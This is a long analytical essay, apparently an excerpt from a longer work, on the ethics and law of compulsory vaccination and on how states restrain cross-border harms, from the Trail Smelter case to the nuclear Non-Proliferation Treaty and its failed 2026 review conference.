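
In 2017 Italy raised the number of compulsory childhood vaccines from four to ten, adding measles. Parents who refused risked a fine of €100 to €500, and nurseries could turn their children away. The share of two-year-olds with a first dose of measles vaccine rose from about 87% in 2016 to about 94% in 2019. A large measles outbreak in Italy in 2017 would also have persuaded some parents to vaccinate, even without the law.

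Few students used religious exemptions when New York ended them in 2019, so the repeal could raise the state's average vaccination rate only slightly. It mattered most in the schools where those students were concentrated, and some of these schools ignored it. According to the Second Circuit, state officials audited three Amish schools more than two years later and found that they were still admitting children without proof of vaccination. The schools and parents who sued alleged that another 66,000 students across the state were unvaccinated and had no exemption, but the court dismissed this as speculation.

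Dutch politicians expected this kind of resistance. In *Inducing Immunity?*, Pierik and Verweij (2024) describe a measles outbreak in 2013–14 that mainly affected orthodox Protestant communities in the Netherlands. It caused 2,700 reported cases, put 182 children in hospital and killed one. The government only recommended vaccination, because the prevailing view was that committed objectors would disobey a legal duty. That may be true of the most committed, but the results from California and Italy suggest that many other parents are undecided or busy, and that a legal requirement leads them to vaccinate.

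Whether coercion is necessary depends on what milder measures have achieved. Childress and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use force. For example, if paying tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment works as well as detaining them, officials should pay them. Sweden has usually kept first-dose measles coverage above 95% without compulsion, so a mandate there would be hard to defend. Utah also lets parents decide, but its coverage is well below the usual target, so the case for a stricter rule is much better there. Necessity is easy to show for a plant whose smoke blows into another state. The Portland plant's owners gained nothing by cleaning up, and in more than fifty years they had not done so voluntarily.

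### How strict the rule should be

In 2007 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, ranked public health measures on an "intervention ladder" by how much they restrict liberty. The more restrictive the measure, the stronger a government's justification has to be.

| Rung | Measles vaccination | Smoke from a coal plant |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, or monitor | Count cases | Measure the air |
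| Provide information | Send parents the evidence | Publish each plant's emissions |
| Enable choice | Offer free vaccine at school | Connect cleaner plants to the grid |
| Change the default | Vaccinate at school unless parents opt out | Supply clean electricity unless customers opt out |
| Offer incentives | Pay families that vaccinate | Subsidize filters |
| Impose disincentives | Fine families that refuse | Tax each ton |
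| Restrict choice | Keep unvaccinated children out of school | Limit emissions |
| Eliminate choice | Vaccinate by force | Close the plant |

The principle of least restrictive means requires a government to choose the policy that limits liberty least while still achieving its goal. Intermediate policies can also be useful. In 2014 California began requiring parents to talk to a health worker before claiming a belief exemption from vaccination, and within a year the share of kindergartners with an exemption fell by about a fifth. The requirement placed little burden on parents, but most of the exemptions remained.

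The order of the rungs is a rough guide, because the same rule burdens some families more than others. A wealthy couple can hire a tutor if a school turns their child away. Krystle and Anthony Perry of West Virginia could not easily teach their daughter at home, because Krystle was the family's only earner and Anthony was totally disabled. For them a modest fine would have been much milder than exclusion, though it is just one rung lower. A tax on smoke may achieve as much as a limit at less cost. A limit on a particular plant makes more sense if the plant is directly upwind of a city, where a uniform tax would be too low.

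Proportionality means weighing what a restriction achieves against the burdens it imposes. Suppose that 1,000 well-vaccinated towns of 10,000 people each have 100 children unvaccinated because of refusals, and that the measles virus reaches each town once. If R0 is 15, the refusals lead to about 650 extra cases across all the towns, most of them in other families. At the rates among known American patients in 2026, about 70 of these people would need hospital care and one would die. Many mild cases go uncounted, so the true figures might be half as high or less. If the 100,000 children had their two doses instead, about 30 would have a seizure brought on by fever, which is frightening but very rarely does lasting harm, and perhaps none would have a severe allergic reaction.

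This comparison favors a requirement even without counting the protection that the 100,000 children would gain. It also leaves out how much some parents would hate to comply, which has no agreed monetary value. Their distress matters, but it would have to be very large to outweigh dozens of hospital stays among people who had no say. Resources for the Future estimates that the health benefits lost through the 2026 repeal are more than twice its savings, which also favors requirements for American power plants.

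Fairness concerns who carries the burden. School vaccination requirements fall on children, although adults can spread measles just as well. West Virginia's law doesn't cover adults who work in schools, "learning pods" (groups of children whose parents teach them together) or small private "microschools". A fairer law would cover everyone who regularly shares a room with children, and the state would at least supply the vaccine free. An emission limit can put miners and plant workers out of a job to protect people downwind, so it would be fair to give those workers some of the savings in medical costs, for example as pensions or retraining.

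Officials owe an explanation to the people they restrict as well as to the people they protect. New York's legislators debated the repeal openly before passing it by 84 votes to 61 in the Assembly and 36 to 26 in the Senate. When Maine ended its religious exemption, 71% of voters approved the change in a referendum. A majority can still be wrong, but open debate forces its leaders to produce evidence that opponents can challenge. By this standard, the EPA's decision to stop counting the health benefits of air pollution rules is a serious fault, because people downwind cannot find out from the agency what they stand to lose.

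### Gunfire and herd immunity

The American philosopher Jessica Flanigan, in *A Defense of Compulsory Vaccination* (2014), compares refusing vaccination to celebratory gunfire. In her example, your neighbors shoot into the air on Independence Day, and a bullet lodges in your shoulder. The man who fired it did not aim at you, thought the odds of hitting anyone were tiny and may never learn what he did. He still acted wrongly, and in Arizona shooting at random is a felony even if nobody gets hurt. Flanigan also imagines a Memorial Day party where a vaccinated boy catches whooping cough from another guest and is ill for two months. In her view, nobody has a right to impose either risk on others.

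Flanigan would permit compulsion if an illness is contagious, if the people exposed have done nothing to make themselves liable to the harm, if vaccination is necessary and effective, and if requiring it doesn't violate anyone's right of self-defense. A child for whom the vaccine was dangerous could appeal to that right. She wants governments to use the least coercion that achieves mass immunity. Her suggestions include excluding refusers from public services and some jobs, fining them, and making them pay damages to anyone they infect. She accepts that a vaccine against a nearly eradicated disease may not meet her conditions.

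Her comparison with a man who shoots for fun shows why the law need not wait for someone to get hurt. But like the comparison with driving without brakes, it overstates how dangerous it is to refuse a vaccine. The man also gives up only a little fun when he stops shooting and, unlike someone who is vaccinated, takes no medical risk.

The whooping cough example raises another difficulty. By Flanigan's own figures, the vaccine is only 70–85% effective, and many adults have never had a booster. The boy at the party may have caught the disease from a guest who had merely forgotten one. If refusing a vaccine is like firing a gun, then forgetting a booster is too, and most adults would be guilty. Flanigan could accept this and argue that boosters should be compulsory for adults too, which few governments have tried.

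Pierik and Verweij separate two reasons for compulsory vaccination that Flanigan does not distinguish. One is that a person who refuses may infect someone directly, and the other is that everyone should contribute to herd immunity. Flanigan describes Stephanie Tatel, who was looking for daycare for her two-year-old son with leukemia and found that one child at an otherwise ideal place was unvaccinated. The danger to her son came from one identifiable child, so this was a case of possible direct harm.

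The risk of direct harm to others best justifies temporary measures, such as keeping unvaccinated children home from school while measles is spreading in their county. When there is no measles within a thousand miles, the chance that a particular child will infect a classmate this month is close to zero, so a school that still requires vaccination has to justify this by herd immunity. Vaccination is then more like paying taxes or serving in the common defense, which Mill thought society could require. People have to be vaccinated in advance because a town can't build immunity in the week after the virus arrives.

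A duty to contribute makes sense only if the contribution helps. By 2023, the COVID-19 vaccines did so little to stop spread that neither reason supported making them compulsory. The duty also becomes less urgent as vaccination coverage rises, although for measles each refusal adds some risk even above the herd immunity threshold.

### Bodily integrity and omission

A doctor may not treat a competent adult who refuses, even to save the patient's life. Opponents of compulsory vaccination say this right to bodily integrity should protect them too. School employees in Los Angeles relied on it when they challenged the district's COVID-19 vaccine requirement, which the district later dropped. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear their case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Deny Review of Los Angeles Schools' Vaccine Mandate* (2026).

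The right to refuse treatment is strongest when the patient alone bears the consequences, because its main purpose is to stop other people from deciding what is good for him. Refusing a measles vaccine also affects others. Even so, a government would need a far better reason to vaccinate a child by force than to keep the child out of school, because exclusion still lets the parents decide about the vaccine. This justification for exclusion is weaker when parents have poor alternatives to school. When the Perrys struggled to teach their daughter at home, they faced possible prosecution for failing to educate her, which left them little real choice.

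When the patient is a young child, the right also doesn't quite belong to the parents, because they are deciding what happens to the child's body, and the child may want the protection later.

Refusing to vaccinate a child may seem less serious than firing a gun because the parent does nothing. Failing to help a stranger is usually less wrong than hurting one, and Mill thought that compelling people to act called for special care. Flanigan answers that this objection treats a world without vaccines as normal. She argues that nobody measures other harms against a lawless state of nature, so refusal should count as a departure from a policy of mass immunization, just as gunfire is a departure from a ban on gunfire. But the dispute is about whether the state may adopt such a policy, so she can't assume one as her starting point.

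Her examples of disease are more persuasive. A company that exposes its workers to a carcinogen without telling them does wrong, and so does a person who carelessly infects an uninformed partner, even though nature supplies the cancer and the germs. A parent who sends an unvaccinated child to school likewise acts, by bringing a possible source of infection into a room that others have to share. A school vaccination requirement restricts this act but demands nothing of parents who keep the child at home, so it largely avoids Mill's worry about compelling people to act. That worry would still apply to a fine for every family that refuses vaccination, including those who keep the child at home.

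### Conscience and vaccine injury

Many religious objectors point to a link between vaccines and abortion. Manufacturers grow the viruses for some vaccines in cells descended from two fetuses aborted in the 1960s. The American Academy of Pediatrics says that no new fetuses are involved and that no fetal tissue remains after purification, as Inquisitr's *Supreme Court denies James Childs' request for religious exemption to Maine vaccine* (2026) reports. These facts may reassure some parents, but others will not want to benefit from an old wrong. Their reasoning resembles the clean hands principle, since they refuse to take part in something they consider evil even though their refusal can't undo it. But the same principle counts against refusing vaccination if that means joining a group that puts infants at risk.

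A state could excuse sincere objectors if they were few and lived far apart, but in New York they were numerous and clustered. Before the repeal, students there had about five religious exemptions for every medical one, and the use of religious exemptions had tripled or quadrupled in some areas. Officials who grant such exemptions must either judge whose faith is genuine, which they do badly, or accept every claim, which rewards people who invent one. Pierik and Verweij conclude that a fair and feasible exemption policy is impossible. That is probably too pessimistic for a place with 98% coverage and scattered objectors, but it describes New York in 2019 well.

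Even if vaccine injuries are rare, a legal duty to vaccinate will eventually hurt a child who would otherwise have stayed well. Compensation partly answers this objection. Since 1988 the United States has run a fund for people injured by routine vaccines. It is financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed at $2.25. Families don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. If a listed injury appears within a set time after the injection, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it, much as the government presumes that fallout caused the cancers of people who lived downwind of nuclear tests. The program has compensated about one person for every million doses.

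Compensation for vaccine injuries doesn't restore a child's health, but it moves part of the cost from one unlucky family to everyone who benefits from the immunity. A government that compels vaccination without offering compensation has a much weaker claim to fairness. Families downwind of a coal plant have no comparable fund.

### From a five-dollar fine to sterilization

The leading American case began in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where residents had to be vaccinated during a smallpox epidemic or pay a five-dollar fine. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused to do either. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to two and held that a community may protect itself against an epidemic. Justice John Marshall Harlan's opinion also allowed courts to step in if a measure was arbitrary or went far beyond what public safety required, or if an adult's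 health made vaccination dangerous.

Twenty-two years later, the court relied on *Jacobson* to uphold forced sterilization in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Virginia wanted to sterilize Carrie Buck, a young mother in a state institution whom officials had labeled feeble-minded. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes", and *Jacobson* was the only precedent he cited. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people during the twentieth century, and the court has never formally overruled *Buck*.

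Buck's sterilization met none of the conditions for restricting liberty. Her having children put nobody at risk, and the theory of heredity behind the law was false. The state forced irreversible surgery on a woman who had no power to resist, whereas Jacobson could refuse vaccination by paying a five-dollar fine. Holmes took from *Jacobson* only the idea that individuals must sometimes make sacrifices for the public, and left out Harlan's limits. Anyone who cites *Jacobson* in favor of a mandate should therefore cite those limits too.

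The European Court of Human Rights applied conditions much like those of Childress and colleagues in *Vavřička v. Czech Republic* (2021). Czech authorities had fined Pavel Vavřička about €110 for refusing to have his two teenagers vaccinated against polio, hepatitis B and tetanus, and had kept several other families' children out of preschool. The judges asked whether the interference with private life had a legitimate aim and was proportionate, and by sixteen votes to one they found no violation. They took into account that nobody vaccinated the children by force, that Vavřička could be fined only once, and that the younger children could still go to primary school. For tetanus, where herd immunity plays no part, the judges relied on protection of the child.

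### Religious exemptions in American courts

American courts usually ask less of a state. Since *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), a neutral and generally applicable law that burdens religion needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, which requires little more than that the law might plausibly work. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion named compulsory vaccination among the duties that a stricter test would endanger. A law that is not neutral or not generally applicable must pass strict scrutiny. It must serve a compelling aim and be narrowly tailored to it, which comes close to requiring the least restrictive means.

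During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Supreme Court made strict scrutiny easier to trigger by holding that a law is not generally applicable if it treats any comparable secular activity better than religious activity. Objectors to school vaccines now point to medical exemptions, arguing that an unvaccinated child can spread a virus whatever the reason for the exemption.

In June 2026, the Second Circuit rejected the comparison between medical and religious exemptions in *Miller v. McDonald*, the case of the three Amish schools. A New York medical exemption covers one specific vaccine, must be renewed every year and ends when the vaccine is safe for that child, while the religious exemption covered all vaccines for as long as the child was at school. Medical exemptions also serve the law's purpose, since they protect children whom a vaccine would harm. The Amish argued that their few pupils posed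 less risk than all the medically exempt children. The judges replied that courts must compare "aggregations of individual behaviors" rather than single cases, and that schools where almost nobody is vaccinated were what had alarmed the legislature.

A court that reasons about aggregates treats each refusal as part of a group, as the clean hands principle does, so the result depends on which group the court chooses. Amish pupils are few compared with everyone who has a medical exemption, but religious objectors of all faiths were a much larger group. The larger group seems the right choice, because a court that excused the Amish could hardly refuse other sincere objectors. The decision is less convincing about what the objectors lose. The judges explained why a medical exemption promotes health, but the rational connection test did not require them to weigh the parents' faith against the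 risk.

In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court had given religious parents another way to challenge government policies. It held, six to three, that Maryland parents could withdraw their young children from lessons that used storybooks with LGBTQ characters. A policy that substantially interferes with a child's religious development must now pass strict scrutiny even if it is neutral and general. On 8 December 2025, without giving reasons, the court set aside an earlier ruling against the Amish and told the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of *Mahmoud*.

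*Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal*, a Harvard Law Review Forum essay, reports that the Supreme Court had never before set aside a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions. The Court did so through a GVR, an order that grants a petition, vacates the judgment and remands the case. The essay argues that the order makes sense only if the justices think *Mahmoud* applies beyond lessons, and that it is hard for parents to teach their children to refuse vaccines for religious reasons while vaccinating them.

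Two appeals courts have since disagreed. The Second Circuit ruled against the Amish again. It accepted that vaccination might burden the parents more heavily than a storybook would, but held that the burden was of a different kind because New York's law does not affect what children learn or require them to affirm anything. The schools' $118,000 in fines therefore stand. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson reached the same conclusion in *Perry v. Marteney* (2026), which the Fourth Circuit decided against the Perrys by two votes to one.

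The Perrys' case is the hardest for defenders of mandates. Their daughter attended a public school entirely online for 16 months, until officials learned that she was not fully vaccinated and removed her. Wilkinson noted that some risk remained because online pupils may join school activities and must come in for periodic tests. He held that estimating this risk was a task for legislatures. Judge Paul Niemeyer dissented, reasoning that an exemption for online pupils would hardly affect the state's fight against disease.

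Wilkinson may be right that the rule is constitutional, since the test he applied is so easy to pass, but the dissent has the better ethical argument. West Virginia could have required vaccination only of online pupils who came into a school building, or let the girl take her tests alone. Yet it lets unvaccinated children sit together in learning pods and microschools, where measles can spread. A rule that restricts the safer child and not the riskier ones fails the tests of least restrictive means and fair burdens.

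If courts applied strict scrutiny to school vaccine requirements, a measles requirement for ordinary classrooms would have a good chance of surviving, because the danger to others is great and weaker policies have often failed. The state would have a weaker case for requiring tetanus vaccination, or for requiring vaccination of pupils who study online.

The Supreme Court has not said which test applies. On 3 December 2026 it refused an emergency request from James Childs of Maine, whose son could not start eighth grade without the required vaccines. Childs accepted that Maine may require vaccination, but argued that his faith should count as much as other children's medical reasons. Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch would have granted the request, according to NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026). The order did not decide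 whether Maine's law is constitutional, and the lawsuit continues. The court had turned down a Catholic mother from New York in September and a California parent the year before, as Mark (2026) reports in *Supreme Court declines Catholic mother's bid for son's vaccine exemption in N.Y.*

These refusals are weak evidence of how the justices would rule after a full hearing. In a 2021 case about Maine's health workers, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, said the court should be reluctant to use emergency requests to preview its final view. The Amish have asked for a full hearing, and the justices are expected to decide within weeks whether to grant one, according to Inquisitr, which cites USA Today. Granting a hearing takes four votes. The Perrys filed their own petition in September.

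### States that are loosening their rules

Every state still requires vaccines for school, but 45 excuse parents who object on religious or philosophical grounds, according to *West Virginia Family Asks Supreme Court to Hear Vaccine Exemption Case* (2026), an account by the Perrys' lawyers at Alliance Defending Freedom. A victory for the Amish or the Perrys would therefore matter most in the other five states, which are California, Connecticut, Maine, New York and West Virginia.

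Mississippi belonged to that group until 2023, when a federal judge ordered it to offer religious exemptions. West Virginia's governor, Patrick Morrisey, told officials in January 2025 to accept them too, but the Fourth Circuit found in April 2026 that state law still provided none. In September 2025 Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced a plan to end every vaccine mandate in the state. The health department could drop some requirements itself, including those for chickenpox and hepatitis B, but only the legislature could change the measles requirement, which was set by statute.

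## How states restrain one another without a common authority

New York could fine three Amish schools for admitting unvaccinated pupils, and federal judges could decide whether the fines should stand. No court has that power over a government that endangers people in another country. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, can decide a case only if both sides have accepted its authority. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or military action, but any of its five permanent members, the only states allowed nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, can veto the order.

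States restrain one another mainly through treaties and customary law, the practices that states generally follow because they think the law requires it. A government can refuse to join a treaty and can leave most of those it has joined. A rule lasts only if most states want to keep it, or if other states can penalize those that break it.

### The no-harm rule

In the 1920s and 1930s a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, seven miles from the border, sent sulfur dioxide down the Columbia valley into Washington State. The fumes damaged crops, trees and soil, according to UNEP, the UN's environment agency. In 1935 the United States and Canada agreed to let an American, a Canadian and a Belgian settle the dispute and promised to comply with their decision, as *Trail Smelter Arbitration (US v. Canada)* (1941) records.

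The tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 in 1938, on top of $350,000 that Canada had already agreed to pay for earlier damage. In 1941 it rejected a claim for another $34,807 because it found no new damage, but ordered the smelter to control its emissions. It also stated a general rule that no state may use its territory, or let anyone else use it, "in such a manner as to cause injury by fumes" in another state, if the injury is serious and the evidence clear and convincing.

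This case began the no-harm rule, under which a state must take due care that activities under its control do not significantly damage other states. It was a limited precedent because Canada had accepted the tribunal's authority in advance. The tribunal could also apply American law, including Supreme Court decisions about pollution between US states, which, unlike countries, share a common authority. And the smoke came from one large smelter, so the tribunal did not have to divide responsibility among several polluters.

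The International Court of Justice later extended the rule beyond smoke. In 1949 it held Albania responsible for mines in Albanian waters that had killed more than 40 British sailors, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. Albania did not settle the compensation it owed until the 1990s. In 2010 the Court ruled on two pulp mills that Uruguay had authorized on a river it shares with Argentina. Uruguay had not given proper notice of its plans, but Argentina could not prove that the mill already running had polluted the river unlawfully, so the mill stayed open.

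In a unanimous advisory opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that states' duty to prevent significant harm also protects the climate. Some governments had told the Court that the duty covered only direct harm from one state to another, and not harm from greenhouse gases, which come from every country.

The duty is one of due diligence, which concerns a government's conduct rather than the result. States must "employ all means reasonably available to them" to prevent the harm. A government that wants to license a coal plant near its border should study where the smoke will go, notify and consult the neighboring state, set limits in line with current science and international standards, and check that the plant obeys them. If an accident happens anyway, the government has not necessarily broken the rule, but it probably has if it set strict limits and never sent an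 inspector. A rich state has to do more than a poor one. The Court called the standard for the climate "stringent", and Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* notes that the standard calls for regulations designed to achieve "deep, rapid, and sustained reductions" in emissions.

The Court treats small contributions very differently from the way the EPA does. It observed that all states add to the risk, though to very different degrees, and held them all to a duty of care that varies with their means. It also found a duty to cooperate, because separate efforts may achieve little, as was true of the households in the valley of wood stoves. A government that repeals its limits because its own share of the warming is small would find it hard to defend that reasoning before the Court.

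The International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is not binding, as the law firm Freshfields points out, but a state that broke the underlying duty to prevent significant environmental harm could have to stop the harmful activity and pay compensation. States owe this duty to the international community as a whole, according to another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, so a state may object even if the damage falls mainly on others. An individual, such as a Bangladeshi farmer, has much less recourse, because he can bring an international claim against a foreign government only if a particular treaty gives him that right.

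### A treaty against fallout

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 dealt with nuclear weapons as a source of pollution. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed not to test them in the atmosphere, in space or under water. They could still test underground if no radioactive debris crossed a border. Researchers in St. Louis had found radioactive strontium from fallout in children's milk teeth. President Kennedy told Americans that the children fallout would harm were "not merely statistics".

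Fallout declined sharply. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from atmospheric tests peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts, about 5% of the natural background, and fell to about 0.005 by the end of the century. Radioactive carbon in the northern hemisphere's air, which the tests had nearly doubled, also fell for decades as oceans and plants absorbed it. Some of this decline would have followed any pause in testing, and the superpowers had just finished their heaviest series of tests. But an earlier pause without a treaty had ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union and then the United States resumed testing.

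France and China did not sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and carried out several dozen more atmospheric tests between them. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973. France refused to take part, but announced in 1974 that it would end its atmospheric tests. The judges held that this public promise was binding and closed the case without deciding whether the tests had been lawful. China's last atmospheric test was in 1980.

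The test ban was unusually easy for its members to keep because their own citizens were breathing the fallout, members could detect one another's atmospheric tests from far away, and they could keep developing weapons underground. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty greatly reduced the pollution but did little to reduce the danger of war.

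### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, article by article

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations (2026). Under the treaty, a nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party has to join as a non-nuclear state.

| Article | What it provides | Main weakness |
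|---|---|---|
| I | The five may not hand over nuclear weapons or control of them, or help non-nuclear states make them | Members disagree about whether allies may host the weapons |
| II | Non-nuclear states may not make or acquire nuclear weapons | A state can come close to a bomb without building one |
| III | Non-nuclear states must accept safeguards, meaning checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons | Inspectors need the state's cooperation |
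| IV | Every party may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, consistent with Articles I and II | The same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material |
| VI | Every party must pursue talks in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | There is no deadline |
| X | A party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests | Each state judges this for itself |

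It is hard to enforce the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on acquiring weapons (Article II) while protecting its right to peaceful nuclear energy (Article IV), because the same enrichment process serves both purposes. Power plants usually run on uranium in which 3% to 5% of the atoms are uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, and weapons makers want about 90%. Enriching natural uranium to 60% takes nearly all the work of enriching it to 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the safeguards, can report what a state has enriched but cannot know what its leaders intend. Article X, which allows withdrawal, makes this more dangerous because a state can build up its skills as a member and then leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

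The Non-Proliferation Treaty is usually described as a trade in which non-nuclear states give up the bomb in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* adds that non-nuclear states promise one another, too, that they will not acquire the bomb. Argentina benefits a good deal from Brazil's restraint even if Russia never dismantles another warhead. This may explain why nearly every state has stayed in the treaty despite having complaints about it.

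NTI, an American organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers, credits the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the wider system with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. The treaty alone probably deserves less credit, because many governments never wanted the bomb, could not afford it or had an ally to protect them. But inspections made it easier for the others to trust their neighbors.

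The record on disarmament is mixed. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,200 now, with most of the reduction coming after the Cold War ended. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the two largest arsenals are without agreed limits for the first time in more than fifty years, and that China's is growing faster. Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament campaign, argues that the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty are refusing to obey a law they ratified. They could reply that Article VI of the treaty requires negotiation rather than disarmament by a fixed date, but that reply is weak because they are not currently negotiating.

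### What non-nuclear states have tried

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In 1996 the Court found no treaty or custom that banned the weapons completely. It held, by seven votes to seven with its president casting the deciding vote, that using them or threatening to would "generally" violate the laws of war, which forbid attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. But it could not decide whether the threat or use would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", in which a state's survival was at stake. Three of the seven dissenters objected because they thought it would be unlawful even then.

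That exception covers the situation for which governments say they keep their arsenals, so the opinion left deterrence largely untouched. The no-harm rule did not change this. The Court confirmed that states must respect the environment of other countries, but did not think environmental treaties were meant to deprive a state of its right to defend itself. It held only that a state should consider environmental damage when judging whether an attack is necessary and proportionate. The judges agreed unanimously, however, that Article VI requires states to hold disarmament talks and bring them to a conclusion.

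The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 bombs, tried to enforce that duty in 2014 by filing claims against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan could begin, because the other six states had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the Court's president again broke the tie.

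In 2017, 122 states without nuclear weapons adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 2021. It bans making, testing, having, hosting, using and threatening to use the weapons. According to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a nuclear-armed state that joined would have to destroy its arsenal, and the parties would designate an international authority to verify this. Members must also help people in their own territory whom nuclear tests have harmed.

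None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, so it does not bind them. Its members had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, so most of them gave up little by joining. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually make the weapons seem as unacceptable as poison gas, but it would take decades to judge whether it had. It has already given bystander states a forum where no nuclear power has a veto. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that members rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" at the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim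 aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

### Whether the rules are fair

India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and after its 1998 tests Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". His criticism is fair about the treaty's 1967 cutoff, which allows nuclear weapons to China, which tested in 1964, but not to India, which first tested in 1974. The cutoff rewards the states that took the risk first. A vaccination law that exempted every family that had refused before a certain date would be hard to defend for the same reason.

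Unequal rules can still be fair to the people they disadvantage. Under Hansson's test, the system as a whole must benefit each state exposed to its risks. A non-nuclear state is probably safer with nine nuclear powers than with thirty, but it is better to compare its position with the best practical alternative, in which the Non-Proliferation Treaty holds and the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises also reduce their arsenals. The inequality is harder to justify to other states when those five make fewer reductions.

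A government with thousands of nuclear warheads is badly placed to lecture others about the danger of having one, but its hypocrisy does not make a tenth country's arsenal any safer for New Zealand. New Zealand has no nuclear weapons, so it can object to all ten arsenals without being inconsistent.

A threatened state has a better argument for acquiring nuclear weapons than a resentful one. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Ukraine had never controlled the launch codes, so it is uncertain whether it could have used the warheads as a deterrent. Russia attacked it in 2014 and again in 2022. A government that expects to be attacked next might reasonably think that only a bomb would protect it, and self-defense is one of the few rights that nearly everyone grants to states.

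The right of self-defence allows a state to harm its attacker, but it does not obviously allow it to endanger third countries. A man with a violent enemy may keep a gun, but not enough explosives to bring down his apartment building. Unlike him, though, a threatened state has no police to call, so countries that want it to stay without nuclear weapons owe it some other protection. The most credible protection is usually an alliance with a nuclear power, which relies on the same kind of threat. A Canadian family, for example, would be a bystander to a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, but its own government belongs to such an alliance and so helps to sustain a nuclear threat against Russia.

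### The failed conference of 2026

Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review it about every five years and adopt a final document by consensus, so any party can block it. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without a final document. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Russia blocked it in 2022 over Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupies.

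At the 2026 NPT review conference, the main obstacle to consensus was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026) that the United States insisted on it. Iran refused to accept it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under safeguards. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who chaired the conference, saw that he had no consensus and never put the text forward. Chatham House reports that Russia, China and Iran also blocked his proposal to at least agree on a better way to run future reviews.

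Mark Goodman, in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026), concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional issues, since each of the last three has deadlocked over one. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks that blaming Iran for the failure hides how poor the draft already was. Both have good evidence. The five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, had worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their arsenals, and the final text included only a call for "constructive dialogue". Negotiators had also dropped a paragraph on North Korea because Russia objected. Sethi and Samudra (2026) describe how a passage on nuclear sharing was shortened and then removed, after France had announced nuclear cooperation with eight European partners. Without the quarrel over Iran, the conference might have agreed on a document,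 but that document would have changed little.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, and its next review is in 2031. States can cooperate even in bad times. At the 1985 review conference, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to reach consensus, though their arsenals were near their Cold War peak. Chatham House notes that Israel had destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq only a few years earlier.

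### Bombing a state to keep it from getting the bomb

When inspections and sanctions seem to be failing, some governments turn to preventive force, an attack meant to stop a danger that is not yet imminent. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel argued that Saddam Hussein wanted plutonium for bombs, and that an attack after the reactor started up could spread radioactive material over the city. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack.

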